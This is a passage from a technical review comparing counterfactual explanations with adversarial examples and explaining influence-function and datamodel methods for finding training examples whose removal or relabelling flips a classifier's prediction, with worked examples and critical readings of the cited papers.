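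Deletion is cleaner in graphs, because one can remove a link between two nodes without replacing it. In 2025, Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues compared explanation methods for graph neural networks with adversarial attacks in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*. For classifying single nodes, they restricted the attack Nettack to deleting links, as the explanation methods do. On a synthetic graph of 700 nodes, Nettack reversed more predictions than the explanation methods when each could delete only a few links, so the explanation methods had evidently missed some of the smallest deletions that reverse a prediction. For classifying whole graphs, an explanation method did better than a different attack, but that method was designed to cover a whole dataset with a few counterfactuals, and the attack was not.

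### Are counterfactuals and adversarial examples the same thing?

An attack method can also explain a classifier's predictions, because both tasks use the same optimisation. Wachter's sum contains the model, the original input, a target and a distance. It has no term for the correct class of the altered input, or for whether a person would notice the change. The same search can therefore return a useful explanation for a loan application and an imperceptible attack on a photograph.

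Researchers disagree about whether adversarial attacks explain a classifier's predictions. Wachter and colleagues treat the smallest attack as a counterfactual, but they say that attacks use unsuitable distances, which spread tiny changes over many features, and often produce images unlike any real one. According to Freiesleben, Kieran Browne and Ben Swift reply that attacks and counterfactuals are formally equivalent, and that an unsuitable distance only makes the explanation less relevant. They think what matters is whether the features mean something to people, and they would count income as meaningful but not a single pixel.

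To argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are not equivalent, Freiesleben imagines an image classifier that is always right. It has counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples, because it never misclassifies an image. He therefore defines an adversarial example as an input within some chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the original that the model classifies differently and wrongly, whereas a counterfactual need not be misclassified.

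The definitions also differ in how strictly they require closeness. An attacker may prefer a larger change, because attacks that go further past the decision boundary transfer better to other models. In an explanation, a needlessly large change can mislead. Freiesleben gives the example of two altered loan applications that are identical except that one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. If gender has no effect on the decision, an applicant who receives that version will wrongly conclude that it does. He considers this difference less essential than the one over misclassification, because an explanation can still be useful if it changes the input slightly more than necessary, while an input must be misclassified to count as an attack.

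He also explains why the same search so often produces errors on images. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes are far apart. A nearby image that gets a different label is therefore likely to lie outside that part, where the model has had little training and is unreliable. Tabular data has fewer features and simpler relationships between them, so the model's answer near a real case is more often reasonable.

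Freiesleben's criterion is easy to apply to handwritten digits, because anyone can say which digit an image shows, but much harder to apply to loans. The correct label for an applicant with £45,000 depends on whether that person would have repaid, and no such person exists. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an altered input as adversarial if every feature has changed by less than $\varepsilon$. This rule doesn't require the true label, but it would count a slightly altered input as adversarial even when the classifier labels it correctly, whereas Freiesleben's definition excludes such inputs.

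Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, asked how far the two kinds of algorithm actually agree. They compared Wachter's method with DeepFool and with an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. On a linear classifier with Euclidean distance, all three change the input in the direction of $w$ and differ only in how far they go. With a target score of zero, the gap between Wachter's answer and the boundary point that DeepFool finds is

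$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \lambda\|w\|^2}$$

so the two coincide in the limit as $\lambda$ grows. Pawelczyk and colleagues, who put the weight on the distance term instead, give a finite weight at which the match is supposed to be exact. That result comes from a slip in their appendix, which drops a factor from the formula for Wachter's answer. As they note, their weight can even be negative, which would mean rewarding distance.

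They also derived upper bounds on how far apart the methods' answers can be. The bounds shrink as the original score approaches the target, so the answers must be similar for inputs near the boundary. But the bounds can be very loose, because they include a term for directions at right angles to $w$, in which none of the methods moves. This term grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases, even though Wachter's answer and DeepFool's converge.

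Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the bounds on data about incomes, bail decisions and credit applications, and found no violations. The bounds must hold for a linear model, and for neural networks they computed them from local linear approximations. Their comparison of how the methods ranked features by the size of the change is more informative. On the income and bail data, the average rank correlation between Wachter's method and the two attacks was between 0.88 and 0.97, where 1 means identical rankings. However, they used Euclidean distance for every method, not the weighted $L_1$ distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend. The tests show that the algorithms agree when they use the same distance. The tests do not address Freiesleben's main distinction, because they compare the altered inputs with each other and not with the true labels.

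### Restricting the search to realistic inputs

Many researchers try to separate explanations from attacks by allowing only plausible inputs. Because these are a subset of all inputs, the nearest plausible counterfactual can't be closer to the original input than the nearest counterfactual overall, and it may be much further away.

The simplest restriction keeps each feature within the range seen in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did for diabetes. This still allows unrealistic combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. A stronger restriction uses a generative model, which learns to produce realistic inputs from a short list of numbers called a latent code. The search then varies the code instead of the features.

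*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) does this for images. The method encodes the image, moves the code step by step in the direction that raises the score for the desired class, and stops when the decoded image reaches the target score. On MNIST, the code had 64 numbers, compared with 784 pixels in the image. The method visibly changed the digits' strokes. For example, a 4 became a 9 when its left prong curled over and lengthened.

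The method has no distance term, so how close the new image stays to the original depends only on starting from the original and stopping early. The decoder also reproduces the original only approximately, so some of the difference between the two images is unrelated to the prediction. The size of the change is therefore a poor estimate of the input distance.

Using a generative model also does not distinguish an explanation from an attack. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared C-CHVAE, an explanation method that searches latent codes, with an attack that does the same. If both use the same generative model and every feature may change, they solve the same problem. In tests on income and bail data, their average rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00. Correlations between a latent-code method and one that changes the features directly were lower, from 0.57 to 0.86. The results depended more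 on the search space than on whether the method was designed to explain or to attack.

For text, a language model can serve as the generative model. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) ask a language model to edit a passage so that a classifier changes its label. If the edit fails, the language model receives feedback, such as which words most affect the classifier's prediction, and tries again. Compared with three earlier methods, this raised the rate of successful edits by 78.8% and lowered similarity to the original by 4.95%. Similarity sometimes fell further. On news articles, with Llama 3.3 as the editor and written feedback, 90% of edits succeeded, compared with 42% for a single prompt that asked for a minimal edit, but similarity was 0.53 instead of 0.71, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The procedure stops at the first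 edit that changes the label, without checking whether a smaller edit would also change it.

Altmeyer and colleagues change how the model is trained instead of changing the search. During training, their method repeatedly generates counterfactuals and penalises the model when these differ from real examples of the target class. It also trains the model to keep correctly classifying partly finished counterfactuals, whose features have barely changed. They measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the target class. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced implausibility by about 10% on three of four real tabular datasets and by 6% on MNIST, with no significant change on the fourth tabular dataset.

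The new training had a mixed effect on closeness. When some features, such as age, could not change, the distance to the nearest counterfactual found fell by 66% on one credit dataset, but rose by 18% on another and by 35% on MNIST. The paper attributes the increases to the extra distance that plausibility requires, and notes that small adversarial changes to the input could fool the ordinary MNIST network. Some of the increase may therefore be an improvement, because the smallest changes that altered the ordinary network's prediction were ones that nobody would want as explanations. The new training also produces a different model, so a lender could use it for future decisions, but its counterfactuals would not explain a refusal already made using the old model.

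## Finding the smallest removal set in convex models

Most searches for an input counterfactual follow the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. A similar gradient can be computed for the training data by giving each example a weight, where 1 means it counts fully and 0 means it is absent. The influence function is the rate at which the trained model changes as one example's weight falls from 1. Extrapolating at that rate to a weight of 0 estimates, without retraining, how removing the example would change the model.

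The estimate is most reliable for convex models, such as linear and logistic regression. Training these models minimises a function that curves upward everywhere. With a small penalty on large parameters, this function has a single lowest point, so training gives the same model wherever it starts. Removing an example then has a single effect, without the random variation that complicates retraining a neural network.

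### From loss to influence

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$, which measures the error a model with parameters $\theta$ makes on that example. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the total loss. The gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which example $i$'s loss changes as each parameter increases. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, measures how sharply the total loss curves upward around $\hat\theta$.

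At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Taking out example $i$ leaves the others with a total gradient of $-g_i$, so $\hat\theta$ is no longer their minimum. If the parameters move by $\Delta\theta$, the total gradient changes by about $H\Delta\theta$. It returns to zero when $H\Delta\theta = g_i$, which gives the estimated change in the parameters:

$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \approx H^{-1} g_i$$

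Multiplying by the rate at which the model's output $f(x)$ changes with the parameters gives the estimated change in the prediction:

$$\Delta_i f \approx \nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Statisticians derived this formula in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into wide use in machine learning. For logistic regression, the raw score is $x^\top\theta$, and the model converts it to a probability. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability that example $i$ belongs to class 1, and $y_i$ is its label (0 or 1), then removing the example changes the score of $x$ by about

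$$(p_i - y_i)\; x^{\top} H^{-1} x_i$$

The first factor is the model's error on the training example $x_i$, so an example the model already fits well has little influence. The second factor measures the similarity between $x_i$ and $x$, adjusted for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters.

That adjustment can change whether a training image counts for or against an answer. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at one test image of a 7. Pixel values are never negative, so an unadjusted similarity would make every training 7 count in favour of the correct answer. Under the influence function, many of them counted against it.

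Inverting $H$ takes a lot of computation for a model with many parameters, but explaining a single prediction requires only the product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta f(x)$. Once this product is known, scoring each training example takes one dot product. To check the estimates, Koh and Liang took a misclassified digit and the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. They retrained the model without each image in turn, and the actual changes in loss closely matched the estimates.

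### Least squares, where an exact formula exists

Linear regression by least squares minimises the sum of squared errors. Its Hessian is $N = X^\top X$ (up to a constant factor), where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs. Let $r_i$ be the prediction for example $i$ minus its true value. *Most Influential Subset Selection* compares the influence estimate with the exact effect of removing one example, which statisticians have known since the 1970s:

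$$\text{estimate: } N^{-1}x_i r_i \qquad\qquad \text{exact: } \frac{N^{-1}x_i r_i}{1 - h_i}, \quad h_i = x_i^\top N^{-1} x_i$$

The quantity $h_i$ is the example's leverage. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the example's features are unusual. The influence function therefore always underestimates the effect, especially for unusual examples. If an example has a leverage of 0.5, its actual effect is twice the influence function's estimate.

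The crude lender from earlier, who approves everyone if repaid loans outnumber defaults and refuses everyone otherwise, is a very small case of least squares. If repaid loans are coded as 1 and defaults as 0, the constant that best fits them is the share of loans repaid, and the lender approves everyone if this score exceeds 0.5. With 20 defaults and 10 repaid loans, the score is 10/30, or 0.333. Each loan has a leverage of only 1/30, so the influence function closely approximates the effect of removing one loan. It estimates that removing one default raises the score by 0.0111, and the true increase is 0.0115.

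The influence estimate is much less accurate for several removals. The smallest removal set contains 11 defaults. Removing them leaves nine defaults and ten repaid loans, which gives a score of 0.526, but adding up 11 influence estimates gives only 0.456. Each removal changes the score more than the last because fewer loans remain, and adding up the estimates doesn't account for this.

A Newton step corrects the error by computing the Hessian from the remaining examples only:

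$$\hat\theta_{-S} - \hat\theta \approx H_{-S}^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} g_i$$

For the lender, the Newton step gives $11 \times 0.333 / 19 = 0.193$, which is the true change. The step is exact for every least-squares problem because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere. But each candidate set needs its own Hessian, so the examples don't have fixed scores to sort by.

### Groups of examples in logistic regression

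For logistic regression, even the Newton step is approximate, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well summed influences predict the effect of removing a group. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most groups consisted of similar examples, which makes the effect harder to estimate. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were usually too small, sometimes by a large factor. This suggests that a search for removal sets using influence functions ranks examples in roughly the right order but removes more of them than necessary.

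In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) divide each example's estimate by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is a version of leverage for logistic regression. The corrected scores can still be sorted and added, and they take almost no extra computation. On five datasets of images, text and sound, they were much closer to the results of retraining than the uncorrected estimates were. The correction matters most when a model has about as many features as examples, as in a spam dataset with 3,294 word features and 4,137 emails, and makes little difference when examples far outnumber features. For the crude lender, it reduces the estimated removal set only from 16 defaults to 15, because it corrects each example separately and ignores how removing one example changes the effect of removing another.

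The advantage of the full Newton step also depends on the number of features. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ normally distributed features, where $d$ and the number of removed examples $k$ are both well below $\sqrt n$. For the worst choice of $k$ examples, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the Newton step's error grows like $(k^2 + kd)/n^2$, while the gap between the Newton step and the influence function grows like $(k^2 + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$. When $d$ is much larger than $k$, the gap exceeds the Newton error by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, so the Newton step is clearly better. Once $k$ exceeds $d$, the error and the gap both grow like $k^2/n^2$, and the analysis no longer guarantees an advantage. The worst case matters here because a search for a removal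 set picks the examples with the largest effects.

### Sorting by influence and adding up

Yang and colleagues use these estimates to search for removal sets. Their first algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability for $x$.
2. Sort the examples, putting those whose removal moves the probability furthest towards the threshold first.
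3. Go down the list, adding each estimated change to the original probability.
4. Stop when the total crosses the threshold, and return the examples added so far. If the total never crosses it, report that no set was found.

For the lender with 20 defaults, 15 removals bring the estimated score to exactly 0.5, so the algorithm returns a set of 16. Removing these examples changes the prediction, but the set has five more than necessary.

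The second algorithm tries to shrink this set. It moves the parameters to their estimated values after removing the whole set. There, it recomputes the gradients of the examples in the set and the Hessian of the examples outside it. It then sorts the set by the new estimates and keeps only as many examples as are needed to move the original probability across the threshold. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.

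The new estimates can err in the other direction. After removing 16 of the lender's defaults, the estimated score is 0.511 and 14 loans remain, so the estimated effect of removing each default is now $0.511/14 = 0.037$, more than three times the first estimate. Five removals therefore seem to be enough, and the algorithm returns that number. But retraining without five defaults leaves 15 against ten repaid loans, and the lender still refuses. The first pass estimates the effect of a removal with all the data present and the second with much of it gone, so the average effect over the removals lies between the two estimates. The example exaggerates the problem, because reversing the refusal requires removing more than a third of the lender's data.

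### How often the sets worked

Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on five text datasets with 6,920 to 18,000 training examples each: movie reviews, student essays, messages expressing joy or sadness, hate speech and tweets. They trained logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, using either bag-of-words features, which record the words in a text but not their order, or features from BERT, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. For each test example with a removal set, they deleted the set, retrained the model and checked whether the prediction had changed.

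| Dataset and features | Set found | Flipped, first algorithm | Flipped, second algorithm | Second algorithm's sets that flipped | Average size, first | Average size, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, words | 78% | 78% | 78% | 100% | 247 | 151 |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 79% | 76% | 72% | 91% | 484 | 303 |
| Essays, words | 12% | 12% | 11% | 92% | 352 | 134 |
| Essays, BERT | 9% | 9% | 8% | 89% | 484 | 135 |
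| Emotion, words | 91% | 91% | 91% | 100% | 500 | 345 |
| Emotion, BERT | 83% | 78% | 71% | 86% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech, words | 67% | 65% | 60% | 90% | 808 | 415 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53% | 49% | 44% | 83% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets, words | 99% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 345 | 177 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90% | 73% | 68% | 76% | 858 | 569 |

The second, third and fourth columns are percentages of all test examples. The fifth is the fourth divided by the second, which gives the share of the second algorithm's sets that actually reversed the prediction. For tweets with BERT features, this is 68% divided by 90%, or 76%. Both algorithms find a set for the same test examples because the second begins by running the first.

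Yang and colleagues say that removing the set an algorithm finds almost always flips the prediction, and that the second algorithm outperforms the first. The table supports both claims only in part. With BERT features, between 9% and 24% of the second algorithm's sets failed. Its sets were between 31% and 72% smaller on average, but they never flipped more predictions than the first algorithm's sets, and usually flipped fewer. The averages appear to include the failures, so some of the reduction in size must come from sets that were too small to work. Retraining a logistic regression takes little compute, so it makes sense to check the smaller set and use the larger one if it fails.

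The low figures for essays probably reflect the algorithm's failure to find removal sets, rather than grades that are hard to reverse. A removal set nearly always exists for a logistic regression with a constant term, because deleting every example of the predicted class leaves only the other class. But only 10% of the essays had the top grade, and the algorithm can miss a set when the classes are this imbalanced. If the crude lender has 90 defaults and 10 repaid loans, its score is 0.1. Each default has an estimated effect of 0.001, so removing all 90 raises the estimated score only to 0.19. The algorithm reports that no set exists, although removing 81 defaults would reverse the refusal. For the lender, this happens whenever fewer than about 29% of the loans were repaid.

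When the algorithms found a set, it was often small. The second algorithm's sets averaged between 1% and 4% of the training data, and some contained a single example. Some small sets reversed predictions the model had made with high confidence. Yang and colleagues also used movie reviews to compare ways of ranking the training examples. Removing the examples with the largest estimated effect on the prediction changed the predicted probability more than removing those most similar to the test review or those with the most similar gradients.

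The first algorithm took between 3 and 161 seconds to process a test set. The second took between 4 and 37 minutes, or a few seconds per prediction.

### Training a second model that gives the opposite answer

Han and Ghosh instead choose which examples to remove by comparing two models. The first is the usual model, and the second minimises the same loss but must put $x$ in the other class. This constraint usually makes the second model fit the training data worse. They remove the example whose loss rises most from the first model to the second, because it conflicts most with the opposite answer. They repeat this on the remaining data until the two models' total losses are too close to distinguish.

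Training two models for every removal would be slow, so Han and Ghosh replace the total loss with a quadratic approximation around $\hat\theta$, using its gradient and Hessian. In logistic regression the second model then has a simple formula. If the original score $s = x^\top\hat\theta$ is positive and the second model must bring it down to $-\varepsilon$, its parameters are

$$\theta' = \hat\theta - \frac{s + \varepsilon}{x^\top H^{-1} x}\, H^{-1}x$$

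This closely resembles the formula for the nearest input counterfactual of a linear classifier, where the input moves to the boundary by the shortest route. Here the parameters move instead, raising the training loss as little as possible, until the boundary passes $x$.

The formula also relates the method to the influence function. For a small change in the parameters, example $i$'s loss rises by about $g_i^\top(\theta' - \hat\theta)$, which is a negative constant times $x^\top H^{-1} g_i$. The quantity $x^\top H^{-1} g_i$ is the influence function's estimate of how removing example $i$ would change the score. So, to a first approximation, the example whose loss rises most is the one whose removal would lower the score most. The main difference is that Han and Ghosh update the model after every removal, whereas Yang and colleagues' first algorithm computes all its estimates once.

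The stopping rule may be met before the prediction has reversed, although Han and Ghosh say that their condition guarantees a reversal. Once the removals have reversed the prediction by a margin of at least $\varepsilon$, the requirement on the second model does not increase its loss, so the two losses are equal. If the losses are merely close, $x$ may still be on the original side of the boundary, and only retraining can confirm a reversal.

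They illustrate the method on 100 points in two interlocking half-moons, with a linear classifier that puts one point in the wrong class with 74% confidence. When they updated the model approximately after each removal, the method selected 13 examples to remove. It selected only 11 when they retrained the model instead, and the misclassified point then lay on the decision boundary. The approximation added two examples to the removal set, although neither set is necessarily the smallest possible.

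Another test involved data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the training set. Han and Ghosh used a pretrained image network and 500 training images each of dogs and fish. For each of five test images, they created a poisoned training image with the other label that the network represents much like the test image. The removal sets were smaller after the attack, and in the case they show, the poisoned image was the first example selected. This makes sense because removing a planted image reverses a prediction that depends on it. Han and Ghosh argue that influence functions can't be used for this purpose because they don't indicate how many removals would reverse a decision, but Yang and colleagues' algorithms get that number by adding influences up to the threshold.

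Han and Ghosh also applied the method to spam detection, after flipping some of the labels in a training set of 3,317 emails. They built removal sets for the model's confident mistakes and compared them with sets of the same size made from the examples ranked highest by influence functions and by another method. The removal sets contained more of the flipped labels, and correcting those labels gave the highest test accuracy.

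The evidence from loan data is weaker. It comes from one applicant with a good credit record whom the model classified as a bad risk with 99% confidence. Han and Ghosh's method selected mostly nearby applicants with bad records, which suggests why the model made the mistake. The influence function selected only applicants with good records. The two rankings should agree for small parameter changes, so they may differ here because reversing such a confident prediction takes a large change. Han and Ghosh judge the explanations by plotting the selected applicants, and they don't report removing them and retraining.

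### The same method in econometrics

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, had already used a method much like Yang and colleagues' first algorithm to test the conclusions of economic studies. They compute each observation's influence on the result, sort the influences and add them up, because checking every possible subset would take too long. With 400 observations and an analysis that takes one second, trying every set of four would take over 33 years.

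Broderick and colleagues' most striking example is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The study estimated that access to loans changed business profits by −$4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88, so the effect was not statistically significant. One household had an influence of 4.95, so removing it should raise the estimate to about 0.40. When they reran the regression without that household, they got 0.4. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a significant effect in the opposite direction.

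Rerunning the analysis without the selected observations shows conclusively whether removing them reverses the conclusion. If it does, the smallest set that would reverse it can't be larger than the selected one, however rough the estimates used to select it. Failing to find such a set doesn't show that none exists. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) take the same approach to rankings of AI chatbots, which are computed from people's votes between pairs of answers using a form of logistic regression. They found that dropping 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena changed which model came first, and confirmed this by recomputing the ranking.

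Broderick and colleagues also explain when a small set is enough. Let $\Delta$ be the change needed to overturn the conclusion, and let $\psi_i$ be the influence of observation $i$ out of $n$. Define the noise as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i (n\psi_i)^2}$$

According to the summed estimates, dropping a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can overturn the conclusion only if $\Delta/\sigma \le \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. If the ratio is 0.1, overturning it requires dropping at least 1% of the data. This condition does not include the sample size. More data shrinks the standard error of a result, but not the effect of dropping a fixed percentage of the observations. If the same holds for a classifier's predictions, a removal set of 100 examples out of 10,000 indicates about as much fragility as one of 1,000 out of 100,000.

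### Why relabelling takes fewer examples

The same procedure can find training examples to relabel, but with a different estimate. Relabelling replaces an example's loss under its old label with its loss under the new one, so the estimate uses the difference between the gradients of the two losses. In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss is $(p_i - y_i)x_i$. The estimated effect of removing an example from class 1 is therefore proportional to $1 - p_i$, the model's error on it. For relabelling, this factor is 1 because $p_i$ cancels out.

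This explains why the gap between relabelling and removal was so much wider on real data than for the crude lender. If the model gives an example of class 1 a probability of 0.95, removing it has a twentieth of the estimated effect of relabelling it. An example that the model fits well contributes little to the fit, but giving it the wrong label creates a large error that the model has to adjust to.

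In experiments by Yang and colleagues, relabelling a small set of training examples and retraining flipped the prediction for between 39% and 87% of test examples, depending on the dataset and features. The algorithm found a set to relabel for between 61% and 100% of test examples, but not every set worked. On the loan data, it found sets for 61% and flipped 49%. On essays with BERT features, it found sets for 76% and flipped 39%, so about half of the sets failed. The sets were small, averaging 0.3% of the training data for loans, 0.5% for hate speech and 2.0% for movie reviews, but the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always flip a prediction. Sets of examples to remove were more reliable, perhaps because relabelling changes the parameters more per example, which makes the linear estimate less accurate.

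Smaller sets could also save work for someone looking for mislabelled data. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels and searched for sets of training examples whose removal or relabelling would reverse the resulting mistakes. On the loan data, the average relabelling set contained 11.6 examples with flipped labels and 22.9 with their original labels, while the better removal algorithm's sets averaged 45.6 and 27.0. Only 34% of the examples in the relabelling sets had flipped labels, compared with 63% in the removal sets, so someone checking the relabelling sets would find fewer errors per example, although Yang and colleagues conclude that relabelling identifies noisy examples more effectively. On the hate speech data, the two methods were close, at 87% and 83%.

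## Finding removal sets in neural networks

The influence function is less reliable for neural networks than for convex models. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. In some directions the loss is almost flat or curves downward. The formula divides by the curvature, so a gradient of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01 give an estimated parameter change of 10, which may be much too large for the approximation to hold. Retraining also adds random variation because it may end near a different low point.

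Ilyas and Engstrom say that in large networks, the best previous estimates typically correlate only moderately with the results of retraining. A common compromise is to apply the influence function only to the last layer. With the earlier layers frozen, that layer is a logistic regression, so its loss is convex. But the estimate then ignores how the removed examples affected the features that the earlier layers compute.

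Ilyas and colleagues train a very large number of networks on random subsets of the training set, and use the results to work out which training examples affect the prediction for a given test image.

### Fitting a datamodel

For a test image $x$, the method has four steps:

1. Draw a random half of the training set.
2. Train a network on it from scratch.
3. Record the network's margin on $x$.
4. After many repetitions, fit a linear function that predicts the margin from which examples were present.

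The fitted function is the datamodel. For a training set $S'$, it predicts the margin

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

where the weight $\theta_i$ is the amount that example $i$ adds to the margin when it is present. The datamodel doesn't use the content of the examples at all. The fit minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero. This penalty matters a great deal. Without it, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks predicted margins less accurately than a penalised one fitted to 10,000.

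Ilyas and colleagues use the margin because recording only whether each network was right would discard its confidence, and because least squares is poorly suited to yes-or-no outcomes. They can also reuse the same networks for every test image, so another image requires only a new regression.

For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set. Each network took 17 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. A machine with eight of these processors can train 40,000 networks a day, so training all 300,000 would take about a week. They trained almost four million networks in total, including those for other subset sizes and a second dataset of satellite images.

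On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted margin and the average margin of 100 retrained networks was above 0.99. Finding a removal set means removing a few hundred chosen images from the full training set, which leaves a training set unlike any random half. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen in several ways, and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.98. They say they have little justification for expecting a linear function to describe network training this well.

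Random halves also help when training examples are redundant. Suppose two training images are near-duplicates, and $x$ has a margin of 1 if either is present and −1 if neither is. Removing only one has no effect, so estimating the effect of one removal at a time gives both a score of zero. In random halves, the margin is always 1 when the first image is present. When it is absent, the second is present about half the time, so the average margin is 0. Each image therefore gets a weight of 1, before any penalty. With $\theta_0 = -0.5$, the datamodel predicts a margin of 1.5 with both images, 0.5 with one and −0.5 with neither. Each prediction is off by 0.5, but all three have the correct sign.

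This fails for larger groups. If any one of ten near-duplicates is enough for the prediction, a random half of the data almost always contains at least one of the other nine, and each image's weight falls to $2 \times 0.5^9$, or about 0.004. Training on random tenths of the data raises it to $2 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.77. Ilyas and colleagues also found that datamodels fitted to smaller subsets capture the effects of larger groups of images. But networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 were only 72% accurate, compared with 90% for those trained on half, so they are weaker evidence of how a network trained on all the data behaves.

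### The guided search

Because a datamodel is linear, the $k$ removals that lower its predicted margin most are simply the $k$ images with the largest weights. Only $k$ remains to be found, and Ilyas and colleagues find it by retraining:

1. For $k = 10, 20, 40$ and so on up to 1,280, remove the $k$ images with the largest weights and train 20 networks on the rest.
2. Average the 20 margins on $x$ for each $k$.
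3. Interpolate between the averages to estimate the $k$ at which the margin reaches zero, assuming that it never rises as $k$ increases.
4. Increase this number by 20%, and return that many of the top-weighted images.

For example, if the average margin is 0.6 after 160 removals and −1.0 after 320, interpolation gives a margin of zero at 220 removals, and the search returns 264 images.

The fourth step is needed because the estimated margin is zero at the interpolated number of images, so a small error can leave the actual margin on either side of zero. When Ilyas and colleagues removed only that number, the retrained networks misclassified 67% of the test images on average. With the extra 20%, the figure rose to 92%. The size of the resulting set is an upper bound on the size of the smallest removal set, but only where retraining confirms the reversal.

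The search trains 160 networks for each test image, in addition to those used to fit the datamodel. A shortcut that needs no further training is to add up the largest weights until their sum exceeds the average margin. This is Yang and colleagues' first algorithm with datamodel weights in place of influence estimates. The shortcut's set sizes were highly correlated with those from the full search.

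### How many images it takes

Ilyas and colleagues ran the search on 300 CIFAR-10 test images, 30 from each class. For about half of them, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough to cause a misclassification. For more than a quarter, it took fewer than 100, and for a fifth, fewer than 40.

For half of the images, the preprint gives a count of 250 training images in its results and "less than 200" in its introduction. It describes both as 0.4% of the training set, which is correct for 200, but 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%. The conference version by Ilyas and colleagues also gives 200 in its introduction, but misprints the share as 4%. The two counts may be the estimates before and after the 20% increase, since 200 increased by 20% is 240.

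Some of the 300 images probably needed no removals because they were already misclassified. The images were a random sample, and networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 misclassify 7% of test images, which would be about 20 of the 300. Those 20 would make up about a third of the images that took fewer than 40 removals.

To see how much the datamodels contributed, Ilyas and colleagues ran the same search with other rankings of the training images: distance in the network's last hidden layer, the influence function on the last layer, TracIn (which compares the gradients of training and test examples at several points during training), and a random order within the correct class. Reversing a fifth of the predictions took more than 600 removals with the best of these rankings, compared with 40 using datamodels. Retraining confirmed only 60% of the sets from these other rankings. The comparison used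 100 of the 300 images and ten networks per set instead of 20, but noise is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

They also adapted the search to relabelling. For each test image, they found the wrong class that networks scored highest on average, and gave that label to the training images with the largest datamodel weights. They tried relabelling between 2 and 256 images and interpolated as before. Relabelling 35 images, or 0.07% of the training set, was enough to change the prediction for half of the test images. The ranking was based on the effect of including an image, not of relabelling it, so a ranking designed for relabelling might find even smaller sets.

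### Ranking by visual similarity

Few people can train 300,000 networks to explain a prediction. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, use a single network to rank the training images by how similar they look to the test image. They train it without labels, using a method called MoCo, to recognise altered copies of the same picture. For each test image, they then fit a linear classifier that separates it from all the training images of its class, and rank those images by how close they are to the test image's side. This emphasises what distinguishes the test image from the rest of its class. The ranking uses no information about the classifier whose prediction it is meant to explain.

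They compared it with datamodels and with TRAK, a method that approximates a network as a linear function of its parameters and averages influence estimates over several networks. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the results for removal were:

| Ranking | Networks trained for the ranking | Reversed by removing fewer than 500 | Reversed by removing up to 1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 23% | 55% |
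| Datamodels | 10,000 | 23% | 31% |
| TRAK | 20 | 16% | 28% |

Datamodels fitted to 300,000 networks still did better than similarity, which matched the size of their removal sets for only 14 of the 100 images. The table also shows how much datamodels depend on the number of networks they are fitted to. With 10,000 networks, 500 removals reversed fewer than a quarter of the predictions, while in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with 300,000 networks, 250 removals reversed about half. A removal set may therefore be large only because the ranking was poor.

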